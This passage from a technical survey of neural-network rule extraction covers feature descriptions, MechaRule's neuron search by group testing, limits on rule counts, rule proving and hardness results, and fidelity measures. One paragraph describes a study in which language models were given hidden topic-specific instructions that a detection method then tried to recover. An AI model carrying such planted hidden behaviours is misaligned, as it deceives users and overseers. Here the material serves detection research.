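| 5% to 25% | texts with the skip-gram pattern that also contain the distractor |

The paper does not explain the difference between a fourth and a third, but it may arise because not every feature has a skip-gram rule. Distractors become more common in later layers, which fits the higher figure for the whole model. The last row doesn't conflict with the others because it is about texts, and many features can have an exception that seldom occurs.

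The figures for features are rough estimates. With 24,576 candidates, the search may find a distractor that never appears alongside the pair in real text. It would also miss key features with a slightly positive V, which can suppress the output too by taking attention away.

Texts that contained a distractor also had lower activations on average. When the researchers added a distracting word to the start of texts with the skip-gram pattern, the activation fell further with each copy, up to four. Every added token takes some attention, so adding unrelated words instead would show how much of the fall is specific to the distractor.

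### What examples and weights each miss

The texts that activate a feature most are a poor place to look for exceptions, because no exception applied in them. *DECODE* (2026) reports a feature that was active on "station", "static" and "Stanford". An expert noticed that it seemed to cover every word beginning with "sta" except "state", which had its own feature. Each description looked right by itself, and the expert saw the gap only when reading the two features side by side.

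Even an explainer that detected such a gap would have trouble writing it as a semantic regex. The language has no way to count, and it lacks the "not" that Mu and Andreas's formulas have. A sequence matches only neighbouring patterns, so it cannot express "If … then" with words in between. The explainer would have to put these conditions into the free text of a context. ExplaiNN's pattern language also lacks "not", but it can require a minimum number of items.

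Activating texts also don't show what a feature does. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature of Gemma-2-2B that is active on "on" and certain verbs, and mainly makes the model continue with phrases such as "the basis of" or "based on". Liu and Deng found other features that mostly direct attention in the next layer. They used the weights to identify features that strongly direct attention. Switching these off typically changed the targeted attention at least nine times as much as switching off comparable features. MechaRule also uses interventions to tie rules to individual neurons.

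Weights have the opposite weakness, since they show what could happen but not what does. Golimblevskaia and colleagues measured how many features can be described from weights alone. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate a feed-forward layer. Their program, WeightLens, looks for tokens with unusually strong connections to a feature, runs each token through the model on its own and keeps those that activate the feature. It produced descriptions for only 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Most of the others probably depend on context, which a single token cannot supply.

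For the features that WeightLens could describe, its descriptions generally scored higher on clarity and responsiveness than descriptions based on examples, which tended to be too general. The example-based descriptions scored higher on purity, which suggests that many features also respond to contexts that a list of tokens leaves out. Features that WeightLens could not describe tended to have poor example-based descriptions too, so switching to examples usually does not help with them.

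*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to describe a feature in English from the feature's direction in the weights. Once trained, the model needs no activating texts, but a reader can't trace how the weights lead to the description. Attention rules can be traced to the weights and tested on text. For the web-address feature, the weights point to "twitter" as a possible exception, which a reader can check by comparing addresses with and without the word.

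## MechaRule: tying rules to neurons in a language model

A rule can predict a model's behaviour without describing anything inside the model. For example, "If both numbers are even, their sum is even" fits every model that adds correctly, whether or not any part of it detects even numbers. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) address this problem in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* with a method called MechaRule. It finds neurons that change a language model's answers when switched off, then writes a rule for each neuron to predict which answers will change. Fischer and colleagues had started with ExplaiNN's rules instead, then cut the weights of the units that appeared in them.

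A model may encode a fact that it never uses, so recording when a neuron is active doesn't show that the neuron affects the model's answer. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If the model uses a neuron to represent the year, giving that neuron the activation it has for another year should change the answer to match. Descriptions of features, such as semantic regexes, mostly rest on the weaker evidence of when a feature is active.

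### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

MechaRule's arithmetic task follows *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), a study of how models such as Llama3-8B complete prompts like "226 − 68 =". Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in the feed-forward layers that respond to simple numerical patterns. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. The model answers 158 because several such neurons each add a little to that number's score, a mechanism the researchers call a "bag of heuristics".

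About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for the model to answer correctly. Switching off all the neurons of one heuristic type lowered accuracy on the matching prompts by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. But the researchers had to define the types by hand after looking at activation patterns, a step MechaRule automates.

The two studies use "neuron" differently. Nikankin and colleagues use it for a hidden unit inside a feed-forward layer. In MechaRule, it is one of the numbers the layer outputs, each of which combines contributions from all the layer's hidden units.

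### From predicates to rules

Sovrano and colleagues used prompts with two whole numbers below 300 and one of the four basic operations. The pipeline first gives a language model batches of correct and incorrect answers and prompts it for predicates that might separate them, such as "first operand divisible by 3" or "result between 175 and 200". It keeps predicates that a program can check exactly and that help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and adds a few written by hand.

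RuleSHAP then combines the predicates into if-then rules. Sovrano (2025) designed this algorithm in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* to describe a language model's behaviour without examining its internals. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input feature, here a predicate, contributes to a prediction. It then trains a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. More important features are more likely to appear in the trees. Every path through a tree becomes a candidate rule.

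The original RuleSHAP selects among the candidates with a regression that favours short lists. MechaRule instead starts with a good candidate and joins others to it with "or", as long as each addition improves the match with the model's successes and failures.

To test RuleSHAP, Sovrano gave five language models extra instructions that applied only to certain topics, such as to write at length about uncommon but positive topics. RuleSHAP ranked the exact planted rule first in 57% of cases, compared with 31% for an older method, RuleFit. But it also returned between 943 and 2,316 rules per model. The two methods were almost equal when Sovrano compared which topics the top rule covered instead of how it was worded.

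### Dividing the prompts

MechaRule divides the prompts using up to five of the best rules per model. If a rule's condition is "the first number is divisible by 3", for example, it selects up to 64 prompts that meet the condition and up to 64 that do not from those the model answers correctly. It does the same for the prompts the model gets wrong, and analyses the two directions of change separately.

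To switch off a neuron, the program replaces its activation with an average from 256 prompts while the model generates its answer. A neuron is decisive (an "agonist" in the paper) if switching it off changes at least 20% of the answers in either division. It does not have to affect one division more than the other.

Before the search, a quick estimate based on gradients is supposed to shorten the list of candidates. In Qwen2-1.5B, one of the three models tested, the estimate ruled out nothing, and all 43,008 feed-forward outputs (28 layers times 1,536 outputs) remained candidates. Only testing neurons in groups shortened the search in that model.

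### Finding one neuron among 1,024

Group testing dates from the Second World War, when Robert Dorfman proposed mixing soldiers' blood samples so that one negative syphilis test could clear a whole group. The same idea works for neurons if only a few of them matter.

If one of 1,024 neurons is decisive, finding it by testing them one at a time takes up to 1,024 tests. Instead, the program can switch off the first 512 together, then the other 512. Only switching off the half that contains the decisive neuron changes enough answers, so the program drops the other half and splits this one into two groups of 256. It finds the neuron after ten rounds of two tests, or 20 tests.

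*Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) describes a version that needs only ten tests here because it tests one half at each step. If that half has no effect, the decisive neuron must be in the other. MechaRule tests both halves because each may contain decisive neurons. With ten decisive neurons among the 1,024, it needs at most 150 tests. For k decisive neurons among N, the number of tests grows roughly as k log(N/k) + k. The advantage disappears when decisive neurons are common. If every second neuron were decisive, the search would take 2,046 tests, almost twice as many as testing each neuron once.

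### When a group hides its decisive neuron

The search assumes that switching off any group containing a decisive neuron changes at least 20% of the answers. This assumption can fail when neurons' effects cancel out. Suppose the correct answer leads the next-best answer by 2 points, with neuron P adding 3 points to the lead and neuron Q taking away 2. Switching off P alone puts the correct answer 1 point behind, so the model's answer changes, but switching off both neurons leaves it 1 point ahead, so the answer stays the same. If this happens on most prompts, the program drops the group and never tests P by itself.

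*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reports this kind of cancelling among attention heads in a language model choosing between the names Bob and Alice. Switching off the heads that suppress Bob raised Bob's lead by 2.27, but the increase was only 0.14 when the main heads that promote Bob were switched off too.

Backup components cause a different problem. If either of two neurons can do the same job, switching off one has no effect, so testing every neuron one at a time misses both. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), switching off a group of main and backup heads together in GPT-2 small lowered the correct name's lead by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 total from switching off each head alone.

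Some group-testing methods allow for cancelling, but MechaRule has no comparable safeguard. In *Non-Adaptive Group Testing with Inhibitors*, Ganesan, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2014) study inhibitors, which are items that can stop a group from testing positive. Their procedure still finds the target items with high probability, but when inhibitors far outnumber target items, the number of tests grows with the square of the number of inhibitors.

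A search can still succeed when the assumption does not strictly hold. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) used a similar splitting search on a simulation of the circuit that controls walking in flies. They state that their system violates the assumption, but five of seven runs found a working circuit as small as the published one, with 148 neurons, in 66 to 97 tests.

The second assumption is that switching off many weak neurons together doesn't change the answers. If it does, the program keeps splitting their group and finds nothing, which wastes tests but doesn't cause it to miss a decisive neuron.

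Each test uses a small sample of prompts, so chance can also hide an effect. MechaRule therefore drops a group only if the upper end of its estimated effect is below 20%, which means it keeps some weaker neurons. In one published example, a neuron changed 2% of the answers in one division and 11% in the other, but MechaRule kept it because the upper estimate was 21%.

### How many decisive neurons the search found

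Sovrano and colleagues counted the misses by testing every candidate neuron individually for one rule per model and direction. The cost in the table is the number of tests in the group search as a share of the number needed to test every neuron.

| | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B | GPT-J-6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before any intervention | 71.8% | 55.2% | 2.0% |
| Correct to wrong: decisive neurons found | 120 of 160 | 38 of 38 | 298 of 398 |
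| Cost | 1.96% | 2.63% | 4.06% |
| Wrong to correct: decisive neurons found | 11 of 168 | 3 of 23 | 10 of 16 |
| Cost | 1.46% | 0.42% | 0.41% |

For Qwen2-1.5B, running 2.63% of the tests means running about 1,100 instead of 43,008. Across the three models, the search found 77% of the neurons that turn correct answers into wrong ones. It found all 89 of those that changed at least half of the answers in one division, but only 64% of those that changed 20% to 30%.

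In layer 4 of Qwen2-7B, for example, switching off a group of 475 neurons left almost no correct answers. Switching off one half of the group had a modest effect, while switching off the other half left almost no correct answers. A single neuron in that second half accounted for nearly all of the damage. Switching it off alone left 3% of the answers correct in one division and none in the other.

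The search found only 12% of the neurons that turn wrong answers into correct ones, probably because very few disturbances produce the right answer. Switching off one neuron may turn a near miss into the correct answer, but switching off hundreds of others with it usually damages the calculation, so the group corrects too few answers and the program drops it. There were exceptions, such as a group of 237 neurons in layer 12 that, when switched off, corrected 35% of the answers in one division. One neuron in this group corrected 29% by itself.

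### A rule for each neuron

The program then runs RuleSHAP again for each decisive neuron, this time to find rules that predict which answers change when that neuron is off. The full pipeline used several rules to divide the prompts and found 135 neurons in Qwen2-7B, 40 in Qwen2-1.5B and 310 in GPT-J-6B.

The researchers score these rules with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and around 0 for guessing, and count a rule as high-quality if it scores at least 0.70. If a neuron changes 200 of 1,000 answers and a rule also selects 200, the rule scores 0.70 when 152 of its selections are correct. A high-quality rule can therefore still be wrong about nearly a quarter of its selections.

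On prompts held back for testing, 114 of the 135 neurons in Qwen2-7B had a high-quality rule. When the researchers selected and scored rules on all the prompts, only 41 did. This is odd, because the full data include the test prompts, and selecting and scoring rules on the same data should raise the scores. Small test samples might explain the gap, especially for neurons that change few answers, but the paper doesn't discuss it. For Qwen2-1.5B, the counts were 12 on the test prompts and 10 on all the prompts, and for GPT-J-6B they were 115 and 224.

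Sovrano and colleagues also report that the decisive neurons account for 100% of the correct answers in all three models, meaning that for every correct answer, switching off at least one of these neurons made it wrong. The figure is less impressive given that the neuron in layer 4 of Qwen2-7B comes close to 100% alone, and that for GPT-J-6B it covers only the 2% of prompts the model could solve.

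In 72.8% of the cases that Qwen2-7B originally got wrong, at least one neuron corrected the answer when switched off. Using this to improve the model would require knowing both that an answer is wrong and which neuron to switch off. Repeating the test with 135 random neurons would show how many of the corrections come simply from trying many neurons.

### What a rule about an intervention explains

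By intervening on neurons, MechaRule can show that the model's answers to a certain kind of prompt depend on a particular neuron, which a black-box method cannot show. Anyone with access to the model can check this on new prompts. But the rules describe when a neuron matters, which may differ from what it computes.

Suppose a neuron adds 1 point to the correct answer's score on every prompt. Most correct answers lead by 3 points, but those between 175 and 200 lead by half a point. Switching off the neuron then changes exactly the answers between 175 and 200. A rule that uses this range as its condition would predict the effect perfectly, although the neuron adds the same point outside the range. Measuring how far the correct answer's score falls on each prompt would reveal the mistake, as would checking when the neuron is active, which Nikankin and colleagues did for their neurons.

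The location of the neurons is another reason for caution. Nikankin and colleagues traced the arithmetic heuristics to the middle and late layers, but of the 50 neurons with the strongest effects in Qwen2-7B, 42 are in layers 3 and 4. These early neurons may supply something that all the later calculations need, without representing any arithmetic pattern. The neuron in layer 4 that breaks nearly every answer fits this description. A neuron in layer 26 looks more specific, since it changed 19% of the answers in one division and 4% in the other.

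The results also depend on how the program switches a neuron off. When the researchers replaced activations with real values close to the average, instead of an average for each position in the text, the number of neurons with rules in Qwen2-7B fell from 135 to 50. A decisive neuron also may not be the only one that can change an answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons by giving them activations from another question. A few neurons were usually enough to change the answer, and often different subsets with no neurons in common could each change it.

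Even a correct rule does not explain how the model does the calculation. If a neuron matters only when the first number is divisible by 3, some part of the model may test for divisibility, or the condition may just coincide with another property of the prompt. Finding out which would require tracing the neuron's activation back through the earlier layers to the digits, which MechaRule does not do. It also leaves out the attention heads that carry information about the two numbers to the position where the model writes its answer, because it switches off only feed-forward outputs.

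## How cost and rule count grow with the network

MechaRule used group testing to find decisive neurons in a few percent of the tests an exhaustive search would take, but each neuron still needed a rule. The time to find rules, the number of rules and the time to check a rule can grow independently. ECLAIRE's running-time bound, for example, allows more rules than anyone could read, and ExplaiNN's bounds also cover only its search. Even a single short rule can be very hard to check in a large network.

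### Functions with no short rule set

The number of rules a network needs depends on what it computes and on the pattern language, often more than on its size. For example, a single M-of-N condition exactly describes a threshold unit that is on when at least 10 of its 20 binary inputs are 1.

Expressing "at least ten of 20 inputs are 1" with conjunctions alone takes at least C(20, 10) = 184,756 of them, because each case in which exactly ten inputs are 1 needs its own. A correct conjunction that covers such a case must require all ten of those inputs to be 1. If it left one out, it would still hold when that input was 0 and only nine inputs were 1.

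The parity function of the 20 inputs is on when an odd number of them are 1. Changing any one input changes the answer, so a correct conjunction must mention all 20 inputs and covers only one case. Half of the 2²⁰ possible cases have an odd number of 1s, so the function needs 2¹⁹ = 524,288 conjunctions. With eight inputs, the minimum is 2⁷ = 128, so DeepRED's 128 rules for that version were the fewest possible in its pattern language.

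A network can compute 20-input parity with just 20 hidden threshold units. Unit k turns on when at least k inputs are 1, and the output unit adds the outputs of the odd-numbered units and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones. The total is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

A richer rule language also shortens the rules. Wurm's definition of M-of-N conditions allows "exactly" as well, so ten conditions are enough: exactly 1, exactly 3 and so on up to exactly 19. Keeping intermediate results also helps, because a program can then find the answer in 19 steps that each check whether two values differ. Each step takes two rules, for a total of 38.

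Wurm proved that if a ReLU network's numerical output is not constant, no finite set of interval, half-space and M-of-N rules determines it completely. Such rules only state that the output lies in a certain range when the input meets a certain condition. Where the output changes gradually, another network can give slightly different outputs and still satisfy every rule. The theorem does not rule out exact rules for class labels, which stay the same over whole regions of the input space. It also does not apply to rules that give a formula for the output.

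### Validity intervals: proving a rule layer by layer

Like Prophecy, validity interval analysis can prove a rule instead of testing it on examples. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, gives each unit an interval in which its activation must lie. The program then tightens the intervals in two directions:

- Going forward, it calculates the lowest and highest activation that each unit can have, given the intervals in the previous layer.
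- Going backward, it calculates which activations in the previous layer are compatible with the intervals in the next one.

Each new bound comes from linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. The intervals can only shrink or stay the same.

To prove a rule, the program assumes that the condition holds and the conclusion is false. If this leads to an empty interval, no such case exists and the rule is correct. Suppose a unit is on when 4x₁ + 2x₂ > 3, with both inputs between 0 and 1, and the proposed rule is "if x₁ ≥ 0.8, then on". Assuming that the unit is off gives 4x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 3. Since x₂ is at least 0, x₁ can be at most 0.75, which contradicts the condition. For the rule "if x₁ ≥ 0.6, then on", the intervals 0.6 to 0.75 for x₁ and 0 to 0.3 for x₂ remain, so the program cannot prove the rule. The rule is in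 fact wrong, since the unit is off when x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.

The analysis never confirms a wrong rule, but it can fail to confirm a correct one because it treats each layer of weights separately. Suppose three hidden units pass on x₁, x₂ and their average, and the output is h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃, which is always 0. To prove that the output stays below 0.5, the program assumes that it is at least 0.5 and looks for a contradiction. It can lower the upper bound for h₃ to 0.75, but it cannot tighten any bounds further, so it finds no contradiction. The remaining bounds are consistent with each layer considered separately, and the intervals do not record that h₃ is the average of h₁ and h₂.

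Thrun tested the method on a network that predicts the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its joints. The rules had to state which joint angles are safe and which would drive the arm into the table. The program started from a random set of angles and widened the intervals as long as it could still prove the rule. One of the resulting rules states that the arm is safe if the second joint's angle is at most 90.5° and the third's at most 27.3°. It covers 17.1% of all configurations, but the later rules cover much less:

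| Rules extracted | Share of configurations covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

(Thrun's text gives a more favourable figure, with 11 rules covering more than half.)

The network has only five hidden units, so its size does not explain the long list of rules. Each rule covers a box in the space of joint angles, but the boundary between safe and unsafe configurations is curved. The boxes must get smaller and smaller to fill the space near the boundary, and no finite number of them fills it completely. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that every network has a set of rules that is both compact and accurate.

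### NN2Rules: an exact list for categorical inputs

If every input is a category, such as a colour or a size, the number of possible cases is finite and a complete list of rules must exist. *NN2Rules* describes a way to calculate one from the weights. Its example is a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe, with two ReLU units:

- n₁ = ReLU(4 × red + yellow + small + 2 × medium + 2 × big − 5)
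- n₂ = ReLU(3 × red + 2 × yellow + 2 × small + 3 × medium + 3 × big − 5)

Each word stands for 1 if it applies to the tomato and 0 otherwise. The network predicts "ripe" if n₁ + n₂ exceeds 1.

| Tomato | n₁ | n₂ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, medium or big | 1 | 1 | ripe |
| red, small | 0 | 0 | not ripe |
| yellow, any size | 0 | 0 | not ripe |

The program extracts rules without running every possible tomato through the network. For each unit, it lists conditions, each with the linear formula that the activation follows when that condition holds. A unit in the next layer receives several such lists. The program takes one condition from each list, joins them with "and", and adds up the matching formulas.

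This step can require a great deal of computation. If a unit has p inputs and each has a list of n rules, there are n^p ways to choose one rule from each list. With six inputs and 20 rules each, that makes 20⁶ = 64 million combinations, although most of them are self-contradictory.

The program avoids trying every combination by requiring every rule to use the features in the same order, without skipping any. A rule can be "red" or "red and small", but not "small" alone. Two rules are then compatible only if one is the beginning of the other, and joining them gives the longer one. After sorting the lists, the program can combine two of them in a single pass, and the result is no longer than both lists together. In the example, at most 120 combinations remain. The time for this step grows as pn log(pn) instead of n^p.

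The fixed order saves time but makes the rules longer and more numerous. A condition on the last feature alone requires a separate rule for every combination of values of the earlier features. One of the test datasets describes cars by six features with 3, 3, 4, 3, 4 and 4 possible values, so such a condition would take 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 432 rules.

The experiments used four datasets and networks with two hidden layers of six and three units. The table shows the number of rules for the positive class. The short list contains only the rules that apply to at least one training example.

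| Dataset | Possible cases | Full list, 100% fidelity | Short list | Fidelity of short list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% |

All four networks have nine hidden units, but the longest list has 70 times as many rules as the shortest. Going from 99.2% to 100% fidelity on the income data takes more than 12,000 additional rules, while reaching 100% on the nursery data takes only 38 more.

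### Łukasiewicz networks: training a network into a formula

Another way to get exact rules is to train the network so that each unit computes a logical operation. Łukasiewicz logic allows truth values between 0 and 1 and defines its operations as follows:

- not x = 1 − x
- x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- x or y = min(1, x + y)

A unit can compute these operations exactly if its activation function sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With two weights of 1, a bias of −1 gives "and" and a bias of 0 gives "or". Changing an input's weight to −1 and adjusting the bias to match negates that input. If every unit has this form, the description needs only one operation per unit, so it grows in proportion to the network. However, ordinary training seldom produces weights of exactly −1, 0 or 1.

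*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) compared three ways to push the weights towards these values on six small datasets. Two produced whole-number weights in every trial, one by rounding the weights whenever the network computes an output and the other by penalising values between whole numbers. The third, an optimisation method called Levenberg–Marquardt, succeeded in all ten trials on one dataset and in none on another.

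A unit with whole-number weights does not always compute an "and" or an "or". For example, a unit with three weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes "at least 2 of 3" for binary inputs. Leandro's program splits such units into smaller ones, and the result may only approximate the original.

Only one dataset, the artificial problem MONK-3, gave a formula that needed no approximation: not (body shape or jacket colour), where each name presumably stands for one particular shape or colour. The formula was 97.2% accurate, but the average over ten trials with the same method was 71.4%. Leandro also presents a heart disease formula with five features and 85.0% accuracy, which is inconsistent with the results table, where that training method has 60.0% accuracy with no variation between trials.

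Leandro also adds shortcut connections, which pass a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. The units that do this addition always compute "and" if their bias is −1 and "or" if it is 0, so part of a deeper network can still be read exactly as logic. But the resources needed for Levenberg–Marquardt training grow with the square of the number of weights, and a dataset with 111 inputs already required a workaround in the calculation. The method is therefore far from practical for large networks.

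### When checking a rule is hard

Wurm found that rule checking is co-NP-complete for both ReLU networks and networks that compute with 0s and 1s. This holds for rules with interval, half-space or M-of-N conditions, and for monotonicity rules such as "raising this input never lowers the output". A program can therefore confirm a counterexample to a rule quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in all cases.

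The proof reduces 3-SAT, a famous hard problem, to checking a rule. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold. Wurm builds a ReLU network with one input per variable and one unit per clause, whose output reaches 1 only if the choice satisfies every clause. The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, then the output is below 1" is correct exactly when no choice satisfies the whole list. A fast method for checking this rule would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

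Checking whether a set of monotonicity rules contradicts itself is easy, because a network that always gives the same output obeys every such rule. For the same reason, these rules can never determine the output. A network with constant output may violate interval rules, however, and Wurm shows that finding contradictions among them is hard.

Checking is also easy if every activation function is linear, since the whole network is then a single linear function. But *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that even these networks become hard to check if the weights may vary within small ranges, for example because of memory faults. Unknown weights multiply unknown activations, so linear programming no longer applies. The problem belongs to a class that is at least as hard as 3-SAT and probably harder.

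ReLU networks with few inputs and few layers are manageable too. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo et al., 2025) describes a method that lists every region where the network is linear and solves a linear program in each. Each unit in the first hidden layer cuts the d-dimensional input space along a flat boundary, and n such cuts make at most about n^d regions. The units in the next layer cut each region again, so h hidden layers of n units give at most about n^(h × d) regions.

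For a network with three inputs and two hidden layers of ten units each, this bound is about 10⁶. Adding a third hidden layer of ten units raises it to 10⁹. Keeping two hidden layers but increasing the inputs from three to ten raises it to 10²⁰. An exact rule list with one formula per region can grow in the same way.

Froese and colleagues also proved that, under a standard assumption, no method can keep d out of the exponent of n. They called listing the regions "essentially optimal", but this claim relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which states that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI disproved the hypothesis in October 2026, and the blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) notes that researchers had derived many other hardness results from it. The optimality claim has therefore lost its support, although the disproof does not automatically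 provide a faster method for checking rules. Wurm's co-NP-completeness results do not depend on the hypothesis.

The refutation also makes no practical difference so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm still amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

Hardness results describe the worst case, and some individual rules are easy to prove, such as Prophecy's rule about the last layer of a digit-recognition network.

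### Which layers have short rules

Some layers of a network may have a short description even when the whole network does not. Odense and d'Avila Garcez measured this in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020). For each unit they studied, their program searches for an M-of-N condition on the previous layer. It orders the inputs by the size of their weights and considers only the first N inputs for each N, so the number of candidate conditions grows with the square of the number of inputs instead of exponentially.

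Each candidate gets the score

error + β × complexity,

where β sets how much a long rule costs. To measure complexity, the program writes the condition as conjunctions and counts their terms. An M-of-N condition has M × C(N, M) terms, so "2 of 3" has six. The final measure is logarithmic and runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for the longest condition possible with the available inputs.

For one unit in an image classifier's first layer, the most accurate rule was a 5-of-13 condition, which takes 1,287 conjunctions to write out. A 3-of-4 condition takes only four but made 1.7 times as many errors, and a rule with a single input made about five times as many.

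The main experiments used networks that recognise handwritten digits. They have two layers of image filters, a layer of 128 units and an output layer. With ReLU or tanh units in the filter layers and ordinary training, the results differed greatly by layer:

| Layer | Result |
|---|---|
| Filter layers | moderately accurate rules, simpler with tanh units than with ReLU |
| Layer of 128 units | the least accurate rules |
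| Output layer | short rules with 98.7% accuracy |

Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that the 128-unit layer is difficult because each unit has many inputs whose small individual effects add up to a large one. A short rule leaves out these inputs and so loses their combined effect. Tanh activations level off at both ends, which may leave fewer such inputs.

In the output layer, a longer rule raised the accuracy from 98.7% to 99.6% and the complexity value from 0.06 to 0.7. The rule grew by much more than these complexity values suggest. For a unit with 128 inputs, 0.06 corresponds to about 220 terms when written as conjunctions, and 0.7 to more than 10²⁷. If each rule predicts whether the answer is one particular digit, the baseline for these accuracies is about 90%, which always answering "no" would achieve.

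Layers near the output do not always have short rules. In a third network, the researchers trained the first three layers to reconstruct the images, then trained an output layer to recognise digits. The 128-unit layer had simpler rules than it did in the other networks, but no rule of any length described the output layer accurately.

These measurements are favourable in one respect. The program takes each layer's inputs from the network itself, so errors cannot accumulate across layers as they can in DeepRED. But the program tries only a small share of the possible M-of-N conditions, so better rules may exist for the difficult layers. On small networks, its rules were usually only slightly less accurate than those of CORELS, a slower program that finds optimal rules within set limits.

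### Why shared units need longer rules

Rules about single units also become longer when a unit takes part in several features. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) studied this in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, using networks small enough to understand completely. One network has 16 binary inputs, 16 hidden units and one output. The inputs form eight pairs, and the output should be on if both inputs of at least one pair are 1. Rules about the inputs can express this with eight conjunctions of two conditions each.

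After training, each pair had its own code, a set of hidden units that give both inputs positive weights. The code for x₃ and x₁₁ consists of units 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. But the codes overlap. Unit 4 belongs to the codes of four pairs, or eight inputs, and it responds to a mixed pair such as x₃ and x₄ much as it does to the real pair x₃ and x₁₁.

If the eight weights were equal and any two inputs were enough to turn the unit on, a correct rule for unit 4 would need C(8, 2) = 28 conjunctions, only four of which are real pairs. An M-of-N condition shortens this to "at least 2 of 8" but still doesn't show which pairs matter. The unit's negative weights would make an exact rule even longer.

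Sharing units was not necessary here, since 16 are more than enough to give each pair its own. Adler and colleagues suspect that training finds overlapping codes because there are many more of them than codes without overlap.

In larger tasks, sharing becomes unavoidable. Adler and colleagues trained networks with 32 inputs to detect groups of four inputs instead of pairs. About half of the hidden units had a positive weight to the output, and each of these gave positive weights to about 16 inputs, enough for four groups. With j hidden units and k groups, each group can therefore have about 2j/k units on average. The networks began to make errors when the average number of units per group fell below roughly 1.5 to 2, which happened when there were about as many groups as hidden units.

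Suppose a unit has 16 inputs with equal positive weights and turns on when any four of them are 1. Describing it would take C(16, 4) = 1,820 conjunctions, and at most a few of them would correspond to groups of inputs that the network is supposed to detect.

Rules about several units at once can stay short. In the network with eight pairs, x₃ and x₄ share only units 0 and 4, and the code for x₅ and x₁₂ shares three units with the code for x₃ and x₁₁. A condition such as "at least 4 of {0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15}" could therefore separate x₃ and x₁₁ from both combinations. ExplaiNN's pattern language can express such conditions.

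Adler and colleagues could even recover the pairs without running the network. Their program pairs each input with the one whose absolute weights across the hidden units are most similar. With enough training data, this almost always gave the complete formula. The program assumes that the formula consists of separate pairs, so it would need changes for networks whose task is unknown.

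## What fidelity and rule counts measure

A short rule set is useful only if it describes the network and people can understand it. Most extraction papers measure how well the rules describe the network by their fidelity on a sample of cases, and how readable they are by their number and length. Rules can score well on either measure and still be of little use.

### A rule set that never raises the alarm

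Suppose a network checks 1,000 card payments and flags 50 as possible fraud. A rule set that never flags a payment agrees with the network about the other 950, so its fidelity is 95%, although a reader learns nothing from it about why the network flags a payment. Two better rule sets could have exactly the same fidelity:

| Payments that the rules flag | Overall fidelity | Fidelity on the network's 50 | Fidelity on the other 950 |
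|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95% | 0% | 100% |
| 25 of the network's 50, and 25 others | 95% | 50% | 97% |
| all of the network's 50, and 50 others | 95% | 100% | 95% |

Separate fidelity figures for each of the network's answers, as in the last two columns, show the difference. They also help predict how overall fidelity will change with the mix of cases. If the network flagged 30% of the payments at another bank and the figures in the last two columns stayed the same, the first rule set's overall fidelity would fall to 70% and the third's would rise to 96%.

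Real results can be almost as lopsided. In one test in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023), a set of about 17 rules was 98% accurate, but only 11% of the cases it picked out were right, and it found only 7% of the cases it should have. Raising the minimum number of examples per rule left about three rules. Accuracy rose to 99%, while the share of cases found fell to 4%. Deleting all the rules would have raised accuracy in both versions, since most of the cases they picked out were wrong. These figures measure accuracy, but the same arithmetic applies to fidelity.

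Fidelity also depends on where the test cases come from. Researchers usually hold back part of the data they collected for training, so the test cases resemble the training cases. Rules can match a network closely on these and still disagree with it on patients from a different hospital. Cases from another source, or with values outside the training range, would reveal this. Random artificial inputs are easier to obtain, but many could never occur. It therefore makes sense to report fidelity separately for each kind of test case instead of averaging the results.

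### When the network is wrong

Zhou gives the conflict between fidelity and accuracy a name, the fidelity-accuracy dilemma, and derives it from a single new case t. Let h(t) be the right answer, f_N(t) the network's answer and f_R(t) the answer that the rules give. If the network is wrong, so that f_N(t) ≠ h(t), there are two ways to write the rules:

- f_R(t) = f_N(t) keeps the rules faithful and makes them wrong.
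- f_R(t) = h(t) makes them right and unfaithful.

With three or more classes, the rules can also give some other wrong answer and lose on both measures.

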